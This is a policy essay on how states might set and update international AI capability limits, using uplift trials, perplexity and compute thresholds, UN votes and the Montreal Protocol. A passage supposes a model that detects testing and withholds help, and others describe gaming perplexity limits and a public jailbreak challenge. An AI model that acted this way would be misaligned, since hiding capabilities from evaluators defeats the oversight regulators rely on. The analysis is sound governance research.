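Suppose an international body wants to limit how much an AI model may help a novice with dangerous biological work. Under its draft rule, a developer must add safeguards before releasing any model that multiplies novices' success rate at certain laboratory tasks by more than a fixed number. Someone has to design a test, use the results to estimate that multiple, and propose a cut-off. States then vote on the cut-off, and national governments apply it. A 2025 trial provides real figures for the test and the estimate.

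### From a trial to an estimate

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a dangerous biological procedure. All of them had the internet, and the researchers randomly assigned 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had no AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

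Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that a trial with such low completion rates would fail to detect a doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three.

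To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This is the most useful figure to put before states, although the researchers chose the method only after seeing how few people finished.

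Experts would have given a very different number. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. They overestimated both rates, and especially the effect of AI.

Even in a careful trial, whether a result is significant can depend on which participants the analysts count. In one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, and 55% of the other group did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and that difference meets the standard. Both ways of counting are respectable, so a committee could use either to decide whether AI made a significant difference.

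### Two cut-offs inside one range

Suppose some states propose a cut-off of 1.5 and others propose 2, both within the range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, an assumption that nearly reproduces the researchers' 85.5%, there is about a 41% chance that the true factor is above 1.5 and a 13% chance that it is above 2. Whether the models count as over the cut-off then depends on how much proof the rule requires.

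| When the rule restricts a model | Cut-off of 1.5 | Cut-off of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 95% range is above the cut-off | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| The best estimate is above the cut-off | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| The chance of exceeding the cut-off is more than 20% | Restricted | Not restricted |
| Any part of the 95% range is above the cut-off | Restricted | Restricted |

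The choice between 1.5 and 2 matters in only one row, the row for a committee that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm. Delegates could spend a whole session debating the cut-off even though a clause about proof in a technical annex has more effect.

The trial cannot settle either question. Without misrepresenting the evidence, a government whose leading company makes one of these models can support a cut-off of 2 by pointing out that nobody has proved any benefit to novices, and a government without an AI industry can support 1.5 by citing the top of the range. Under a simple majority, the cut-off would be whatever the median state preferred, as in the nine-state example, and that preference could come entirely from its commercial interests or its fear of an attack.

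JECFA faced wide uncertainty about ractopamine too, but it could set the acceptable intake far below every plausible no-effect dose. An AI limit can't include such a margin, because a factor of 1 already means that the model gives novices no help. Dividing a cut-off of 2 by a safety factor of 2 would lower it to 1, which would restrict every model that helps novices even slightly.

A larger trial would narrow the range, but the top of the range is now 3.5 times the bottom, while the higher cut-off is only 1.33 times the lower one. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, fitting the range between the cut-offs would take about 19 times as many people, or nearly 3,000 novices for eight weeks each. Adding participants would also not resolve doubts about which laboratory tasks are typical.

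### The choice of test

Another trial with models from the same period, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher figure. It gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole range is above both cut-offs and starts just above the top of the laboratory trial's range. If the rule specified computer-based problems, the models of mid-2025 would need extra safeguards under every standard of proof in the table.

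The laboratory trial is closer to the harm that states want to prevent. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that text alone does not teach manual skills well. But Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, partly because participants may not have known how to use the models well. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who used them, so better users could probably get more out of the same models. The laboratory result is good evidence of what untrained people could do in 2025 but weaker evidence of what they can do now.

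The wording of a limit can also affect whether a model exceeds it, even within a single study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked non-experts to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four areas, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. A ban on "expert-level instruction" would therefore have covered much more than a ban on "material uplift".

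Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which was evaluating a model before release. They had to decide who counted as a non-expert, how large an attack to consider (at least 100 casualties) and which improvements were big enough to matter. They noted that these choices differ between existing studies, which makes the results hard to compare. An international body could fix this by requiring a standard test. The test's designers would then make many of the value judgments, perhaps before any delegate saw a draft.

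The baseline may be the most important of these choices. In November 2026, the developer Reflection ran a small trial of whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice plan a biological attack more than the rival model Kimi K3 would. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection did not check whether the plans would work in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection used the result as one input in assessing the added risk of releasing Beam.

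Comparing a new model with its rivals makes sense for a single release, because withholding Beam would do little good if people could get the same help elsewhere. As a permanent rule, it would allow risk to accumulate. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.3 times as successful as the previous one did. None exceeds a cut-off of 1.5, but after three releases, novices are 2.2 times as successful as they were at the start. A vote on the cut-off would therefore do little to limit risk unless states also agreed on the baseline for comparison.

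### Evidence that ages and may mislead

AI evidence also goes out of date much faster than evidence on food or radiation. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the researchers added both partway through. They published their results six months after the last session. In 2012, Codex members voted on the same ractopamine molecule that JECFA had assessed in 2004, but a vote in 2026 on evidence from 2025 would mostly concern models that developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues concluded that biosecurity policy cannot be "a static determination based on current models".

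Unlike a drug residue, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with a model's full help, but the model detects the test and withholds help from half of the participants. The success rate with AI falls to 15%, and the measured factor falls from 2 to 1.5. A larger trial would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Evaluators can disguise their tests, but they can't be sure the disguise has worked.

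The companies' control of the evidence is a particular problem for a rule about release, because the tests must be done before release, when only the developer can grant access to the model. Reflection and Amazon both tested their own models. The laboratory trial was more independent, although one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

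JECFA could publish the human data on ractopamine in detail, but the evidence for an AI capability limit would be harder to make public. A full account of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and the board that authorised publication of the laboratory trial had to weigh this danger. Many delegates would therefore have to vote on a summary, and a government that distrusted the evaluators could not easily check their work.

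### From the vote to national law

After a vote, national regulators would have to decide which models to test, who runs the trials and what to do about a borderline result. Two countries could adopt the same cut-off of 1.5 and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one requires proof that the model is dangerous and the other requires proof that it is safe.

The larger difficulty is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China. If every other state adopted the limit and these two opted out, it would apply directly to very few of the most capable models. In theory, this concentration could also make agreement easier, because the two governments could cover most of the frontier on their own. But in a vote with one ballot per state, the two governments with the most to lose would together have about 1% of the votes, so they would have little reason to accept the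 result as binding.

States could keep a non-compliant model off their markets, just as they can refuse aircraft that fall short of ICAO's standards, and states with large markets would have real influence. But this would not protect them from an attack planned with the model in another country. If the developer publishes the model's weights, people can copy the model and run it almost anywhere.

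### Limits that loosen over time

A limit can become weaker without anyone voting to change it. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to train a model of a given ability. If states leave a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP unchanged for two years, it will then permit models that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start. Engineers would call this a ninefold increase in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for efficiency gains.

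The result depends heavily on the assumed rate and on how long the limit stays frozen. If efficiency only doubled each year, the increase over two years would be fourfold. If it tripled each year and the limit stayed frozen for four years, the increase would be 81-fold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who considers efficiency gains a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

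To keep the original level of ability in the two-year example, states would have to cut the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take a new vote, and states that wanted a looser limit would only have to block it. Because of drift, an unchanged threshold permits more ability every year, which makes the gridlock interval more dangerous for AI than for most other technologies.

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is defined by what a model can do, however the developer trained it. But it depends on tests that go out of date, so states would have to keep replacing them, and each replacement would reopen the question of how strict the limit should be.

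### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry use perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is easier to apply than a human trial. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, known as loss.

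Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up.

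Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not capture the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan argued that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

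A developer could game the measure by making its model look less capable than it is. For instance, it could leave scientific papers out of pretraining, which would raise the model's perplexity on scientific text, and then teach the model the same material later. An inspector would have to examine the whole training process to notice this.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If this applied to the whole frontier, a strict perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and two years under a frozen limit would bring roughly one year's worth of normal improvement. Ivanov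 was unsure whether the result would transfer to closed models, especially if a limit led companies to concentrate on other methods. Such a shift would probably speed up improvement under the limit.

Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but less so against using it as one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. Measuring perplexity takes little computation and no volunteers, and it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Compute has some of the same advantages, but perplexity also reflects gains in pretraining efficiency.

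Neither company proposed that states vote on the limit. If states did vote, a perplexity limit would probably lead to more bargaining than one based on a biological test, because perplexity lies on a continuous scale, like a fishing quota, and no value marks where a known danger begins. The choice of measure would also affect companies differently, because a company that relied more on reinforcement learning would reach a perplexity limit later.

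### How states have lined up

States have not voted on any of these numbers, but they have voted on who should discuss AI. Their interest in AI has grown quickly. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as saying that 128 delegations addressed AI in September, up from five delegations four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

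On 25 November 2026, the UN General Assembly's economic and financial committee, known as the Second Committee, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, the draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. It also covers support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions instead of 47 and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

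The stated objections had little to do with how dangerous AI is. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before proper discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and the United Kingdom pointed out that a divided vote showed a lack of consensus.

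Supporters' reasons also differed. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft appealed to countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in making the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next round of the dialogue.

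The United States would probably oppose a UN body with the power to set a binding limit, however lenient the first limit was. In 2025, it voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes its delegation's warning about a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". The following February, it objected even to the UN's advisory scientific panel, citing sovereignty.

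China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In 2024, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the organisation "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. He was presenting a Chinese resolution on the gap in AI technology between rich and poor countries, and he also criticised planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. A government can prefer the UN because it expects allies there or wants access to technology, without wanting a strict limit on its own developers.

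### What the November vote can predict

The vote is a poor guide to how strict a limit states would accept. Norway voted against the Russian draft two months after launching the Call for Control with Finland. Canada and Australia, which had signed the Call, also objected to the draft. Governments that backed the Call can hardly oppose every UN role. They disliked this text or the way Russia introduced it, and might well support a strict threshold in a different proposal.

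Russia's position also depends on the subject. It led the effort to affirm the UN's role in civilian AI and kept military uses out of its draft, but it voted with the United States against the 2025 resolution on military AI. The Assembly divided sharply in November, but it had appointed the scientific panel in February with only two votes against.

The costs of a numerical limit would also be much clearer than those of a statement about the UN's role. A government can endorse a forum without knowing whether its companies will ever have to change anything. With a cut-off of 1.5, it could work out which models would need safeguards and which companies would have to pay for them. Evidence from fishing quotas suggests that governments start to resist scientific advice when the costs become this clear.

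Experts can also support a limit in principle without agreeing on its level. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about red lines, set by a third party, that would immediately halt a model's development or deployment if crossed. Between 51% and 78%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that these would reduce systemic risk, and 97% thought them technically feasible. The question did not specify where the lines should be, and it assumed competent regulators.

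The vote is more useful for judging which decision rules could work. A threshold that divided states in the same way would fail under consensus, and also under a two-thirds rule, because the 79 supporters were only 58% of the 136 states that voted for or against. Without changing any opponent's mind, supporters would have to win over 35 of the 47 states that abstained to reach two thirds. Zambia's explanation suggests that funding to take part in the discussions might persuade some of them, but their support would not show whether the threshold was safe.

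## Ways to divide the decision between experts and states

States that cannot agree on a threshold might still agree on who should determine it. They could vote on only part of the decision, or accept the experts' threshold unless enough governments object. Several draft AI agreements divide the decision in similar ways, although most specify the initial threshold more precisely than the process for changing it.

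### Who changes the limit in draft AI agreements

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. The researchers call these numbers guesses, and they chose strict ones because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

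An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would inspect training runs and propose changes to the thresholds. The Council would act only by consensus, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions. If the two governments disagreed about a change, the 10^24 threshold would stay in force. The draft leaves open which other states would join the Council.

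A second version of MIRI's proposal, *Article IV*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lets two thirds of the Executive Council exempt activities such as medical technology from the limit. If the agency neither responds to a planned training run within 30 days nor extends the deadline, the developer may go ahead. The version by Scher and colleagues requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in writing, so an overworked agency would hold up runs that could go ahead under *Article IV*.

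An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the same ban at 10^24 FLOP and would regulate models above 10^21. States would hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, while a future agency would be "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The articles on thresholds contain no voting rule and don't specify what happens if the conference and the agency disagree. States would still have to negotiate the agency's creation after signing.

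Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. How easily it could do so would depend largely on whether one institute could order a pause or several had to agree. They also reviewed other proposals, in which the threshold for international regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Supporters of a treaty thus differ by a factor of 10,000, nearly as much as the nine invented states do.

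Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" focus more on inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of safety institutes. Like the IAEA, it would spread the technology's benefits and monitor safeguards. Under a companion agreement, only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced AI chips. This would give countries a strong reason to join, because some steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. But the agency would mainly harmonise and monitor national rules, so copying the IAEA would not by itself determine who sets the threshold. If the agency also copied the IAEA's procedures, a board of states would approve standards by consensus.

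Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks who would decide that a compute limit can be relaxed. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would spend up to five years working out conditions for safe development, which the states in the agreement would then have to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. The limit apparently lapses if they agree on nothing, so a government that wants no limit only has to refuse every proposal. Under the MIRI draft, the same refusal would leave the 10^24 limit in place, so the outcome when talks fail can matter as much as the voting rule.

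### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest precedent for dividing the decision is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. It followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which provided for research and monitoring but required no cuts. Both treaties now have 198 parties.

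Three expert panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. One studies the ozone layer, another studies the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and the third studies the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. States must amend the treaty to control a new chemical, and an amendment needs ratification. They can change the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically.

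*Article 2*, a treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme, contains the original rules. The secretariat sends out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. States must base the decision on the panels' assessments and make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. The decision normally takes effect six months after formal notification. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, whereas in aviation states can opt out.

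In 1990 states agreed to replace the consumption test with a double majority, according to the London Amendment text published by UNEP. An adjustment still needs two thirds of the votes, but these must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.

If 105 developing and 45 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 53 from developing countries and 23 from developed ones. Even if every developed country votes yes, the proposal needs 55 developing countries to reach 100, so the requirement of 53 never changes the result. The requirement of 23 does protect developed countries, because 23 of them can block a proposal that the other 127 states support. An AI treaty could use the same method, with one group for states that host frontier developers and another for all other states. If the first group contained only the United States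 and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

States have used the adjustment procedure regularly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists 14 sets of changes from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. States seem to have adopted these changes without using the two-thirds vote. *MOP 37 Highlights* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) quotes UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, as saying that the protocol "has always found its way to consensus when it mattered most". The option of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, since they could not count on a veto. But it is hard to separate this effect from the other reasons they had to agree.

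The most important of those reasons was that companies found substitutes. Industry had resisted restrictions while their cost was uncertain, but a predictable timetable let manufacturers plan research and sell the replacements. At the London meeting in 1990, one speaker said manufacturers were constantly developing new technologies and called the existing targets too weak (UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). Progress has been slower where substitutes are lacking. Airlines still use halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft because nothing else works as well, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

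Money helped too. Since 1990 a fund has paid developing countries' additional costs of complying, and these countries also got extra time to comply. In 2023 states agreed to give the fund nearly $1 billion, its largest replenishment.

Amendments have been harder to agree on. In 2012 states discussed adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier chemicals and do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that states failed to agree that year, and they adopted the amendment only in 2016. By November 2025, 169 of the 198 parties had ratified it. So the binding two-thirds vote covers only substances that states have already agreed to control. An AI treaty could similarly list the dangerous abilities it covers and let a majority adjust the limits, but require ratification to add a new ability.

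Politics also affects the panels. Atmospheric measurements show 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes more emissions of one gas, HFC-23, than countries report and experts can otherwise explain. In 2025, one delegation wanted to ask the panels for more detail about a discrepancy in eastern China, but Sollberger and colleagues report that others strongly disagreed with naming a region. The delegations disagreed about which question to ask the experts, and the panels maintained that their methods were sound.

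AI lacks many of the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. A developer can sell a model with safeguards instead of one without them, but there may be no substitute for a scientific ability that is useful in both medicine and weapons. No instrument can detect a secret training run the way air samples reveal an unreported gas. The protocol's procedure for adjusting limits is also slow. The London adjustments, which states agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to a treaty compendium by the American Marine Mammal Commission. Including the six months of notice before the meeting, such a change takes more than a year. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a compute limit would be more than three times too loose by the time the correction took effect.

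### States choose the risk and experts derive the number

The simplest division follows the distinction between risk management and risk assessment. States vote on how much harm to accept, and an expert body works out which AI capabilities would cause more than that. The experts can then revise the capability threshold without another vote, because new evidence changes the estimate of harm but not the amount states have agreed to accept. ICAO did something similar when it set the vertical distance between aircraft. It stated a tolerable accident rate and left the calculations to engineers.

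The engineers could measure altimeters, however, while AI experts would have to guess how many groups might attempt an attack. As in the earlier biological example, that guess alone could change the limit by a factor of 100. A government that lost the vote on tolerance could then dispute the estimate. States could reduce the experts' discretion by also voting on the standard of proof, for instance by restricting any model with more than a 20% chance of exceeding the tolerated risk. Even then, the experts' views on which errors are worse would affect how they designed the tests.

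Finke considers asking an expert council for one overall forecast, such as the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. States might reject the council's conclusion and be reluctant to sign because they weigh mass unemployment and rogue AI differently, or because they are more or less cautious than the council. Voting first on how much risk to tolerate deals with the disagreement over caution. States would need to set a separate tolerance for each kind of harm to deal with the disagreement over unemployment and rogue AI.

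A council could instead answer narrower questions, but the answers can produce false confidence. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If states had agreed to relax a limit once a model passed the first test, they would have relaxed it too soon.

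### The experts' number applies unless states object

Under default adoption, an expert body's proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority votes to stop it. A few governments cannot block a limit by withholding approval, and undecided or absent governments do not delay it.

The original Montreal Protocol included a cut that would take effect unless states voted against it. From July 1998, consumption of the main CFCs had to fall to half of the 1986 level, unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. This is only a partial precedent, because states rather than experts had negotiated the cut. They also agreed on faster cuts in 1990, so the clause was never tested. Shipping and aviation rules can also take effect unless states object, but only after a body of states has adopted them.

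The nine-state example shows how much the default matters. As before, the states want ceilings of 10^23, 10^24, 10^24, 10^25, 10^25, 10^26, 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. Experts now propose 10^24, which takes effect unless six of the nine states object. States that find the proposal and the existing limit equally good do not object.

| Limit in force | States that prefer 10^24 | States that object | If six must approve | If six must object |
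|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3 | 6 | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| 10^26 | 3 | 4 | Not adopted | Adopted |
| 10^27 | 5 | 4 | Not adopted | Adopted |
| 10^28 | 5 | 2 | Not adopted | Adopted |

The proposal never gets six votes in favour, but under default adoption it fails only when the existing limit is 10^25. If the existing limit is 10^26, the proposal cuts it to 10^24 with three states in support and four objecting. This benefits the expert body and the three states that want 10^24 or less. The state that wants 10^28 loses the most, because the new limit is 10,000 times lower than it wants. That state could have blocked the cut under consensus.

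Default adoption would give experts as much power to loosen a limit as to tighten one. Suppose the limit is 10^24 and they propose 10^27, perhaps because the industry has gained influence over them. Five states object and four are in favour. Five objections are not enough to block the change, so the limit rises a thousandfold against the wishes of a majority. A safer rule would apply the default only to stricter limits and require a vote for looser ones. But a government that expected to want a looser limit later would then have even more reason to stay out.

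Since December 2019, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear new appeals because the United States blocked new appointments. The United States objected to how the body used its authority but could not overturn its rulings alone. Since 1995, members have been able to reject a ruling only by consensus, which has to include the winning side. An AI expert body with similar power would need an appointment process that no single government could block.

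An opt-out would make default adoption easier to accept but would also let the states that host frontier developers ignore the result. The choice therefore depends partly on whether those governments would rather accept occasional defeats than have no common limit.

### A formula for regular updates

States could instead agree on a formula that updates the limit, as the governments that manage Atlantic tuna did for their quotas. For a compute threshold, they could divide the limit each year by the measured gain in training efficiency, and no state could stop the change by blocking a vote. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and developers needed half as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability, the new limit would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

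The formula's weak point is the measurement of efficiency. Suppose efficiency triples each year but the official estimate is that it doubles. After four years, the formula will have cut the limit by a factor of 16 instead of 81, leaving it about five times too high. Developers know the most about their own methods, but they have a reason to understate their progress. A formula would also handle a sudden breakthrough badly, unless states or experts could intervene in exceptional circumstances.

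States would have to agree on a formula's purpose before choosing one, and the formula would then entrench that purpose. Miotti expects the threshold to fall over time so that it keeps blocking the same abilities. A falling threshold suits a ban on dangerous abilities. Belfield describes the 10^26 FLOP threshold in national rules as one that should rise over time, so that it covers only a few models at the frontier. That suits a rule that directs inspectors to the newest models.

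### Temporary limits in an emergency

Even an annual formula could be too slow if evaluators discovered a serious danger during a training run. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could block that approval.

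The World Health Organization has a similar power, but without the force of law. In an international health emergency, its Director-General can issue temporary recommendations after consulting an expert committee. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The 2009 flu pandemic showed that such a power quickly attracts suspicion if the advisers are anonymous.

Temporary limits suit AI because a mistaken 30-day order delays a developer by only a month. If the alarm is real, the order gives governments that month to examine the evidence before the model becomes more capable or the developer releases it. But frontier training runs often take several months, so a 30-day order may only postpone the problem.

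The draft does not explicitly confine the emergency power to setting stricter limits, although its reference to security risks suggests this intention. A treaty could make that explicit. It could also bar the head of the technical body from reissuing the same order every month, since repeated orders could make a temporary power permanent without any vote.

### Public reasons for ignoring advice

A weaker design leaves the final decision with governments but requires them to explain any departure from the experts' advice. A state that chose a looser limit would have to say publicly whether it disputed the risk estimate or accepted the estimate and tolerated more risk. Other governments could then respond to the state's stated reason, and voters could see what risk their government had accepted.

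Arms control treaties impose a related duty on states that withdraw. A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must describe those events and give three months' notice. Finke found similar clauses in several other treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew again in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and rogue states.

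Both governments easily found a reason, and having to give one did not stop either from leaving. However, no other state has left the NPT, which has about 190 parties. The clause explains little of this, because most of those countries had no plans to build nuclear weapons.

The notice period may matter more than the explanation. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, members could leave before it finished building a data centre. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. The notice period would also give other governments time to persuade a departing state to stay, or to prepare for its absence.

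A duty to explain works best when outsiders can check the explanation. A government protecting a national company could claim to doubt the evaluations, and if the test data were secret, nobody could easily disprove the claim. The expert body would have to publish enough of its reasoning for others to judge the government's explanation.

### A vote only for states with frontier developers

Every design so far faces the problem that a few governments control most of the activity the limit would restrict. The MIRI draft deals with this by putting only those governments on the Executive Council at first. The Council may invite other states to debate but not to vote. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer decision-makers could respond faster, and that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China.

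Naval powers tried a similar arrangement in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of their warships and scrapped dozens of large ones. The treaty shows that rivals can accept numerical limits below what they already have. But after a minimum period, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan eventually did.

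A small group of voters can also choose a much looser limit than everyone else wants. In the nine-state example, suppose that only the states that want 10^27 and 10^28 host frontier developers, and that both must agree to any change. They would agree to raise any limit below 10^27, but a limit between 10^27 and 10^28 would stay in place because one state would want to lower it and the other to raise it. The limit would therefore end up at 10^27 or higher, although seven of the nine states want a lower one. The design produces a strict limit only if the host governments fear the technology, as the MIRI draft assumes they do.

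Requiring a second majority among the other states, as in the Montreal Protocol, would prevent the hosts from loosening a limit alone. It would also let the hosts veto a tighter limit, so the two groups could deadlock as they could under consensus.

Excluding the hosts from the vote would not solve the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how tamper-resistant devices in AI chips could enforce an international limit. Even then, a country able to make its own chips could start leaving the devices out. The paper concludes that countries would have to renegotiate the thresholds continuously and reach "some form of consensus". A vote could give these governments a reason to negotiate, but the thresholds would still need their agreement.
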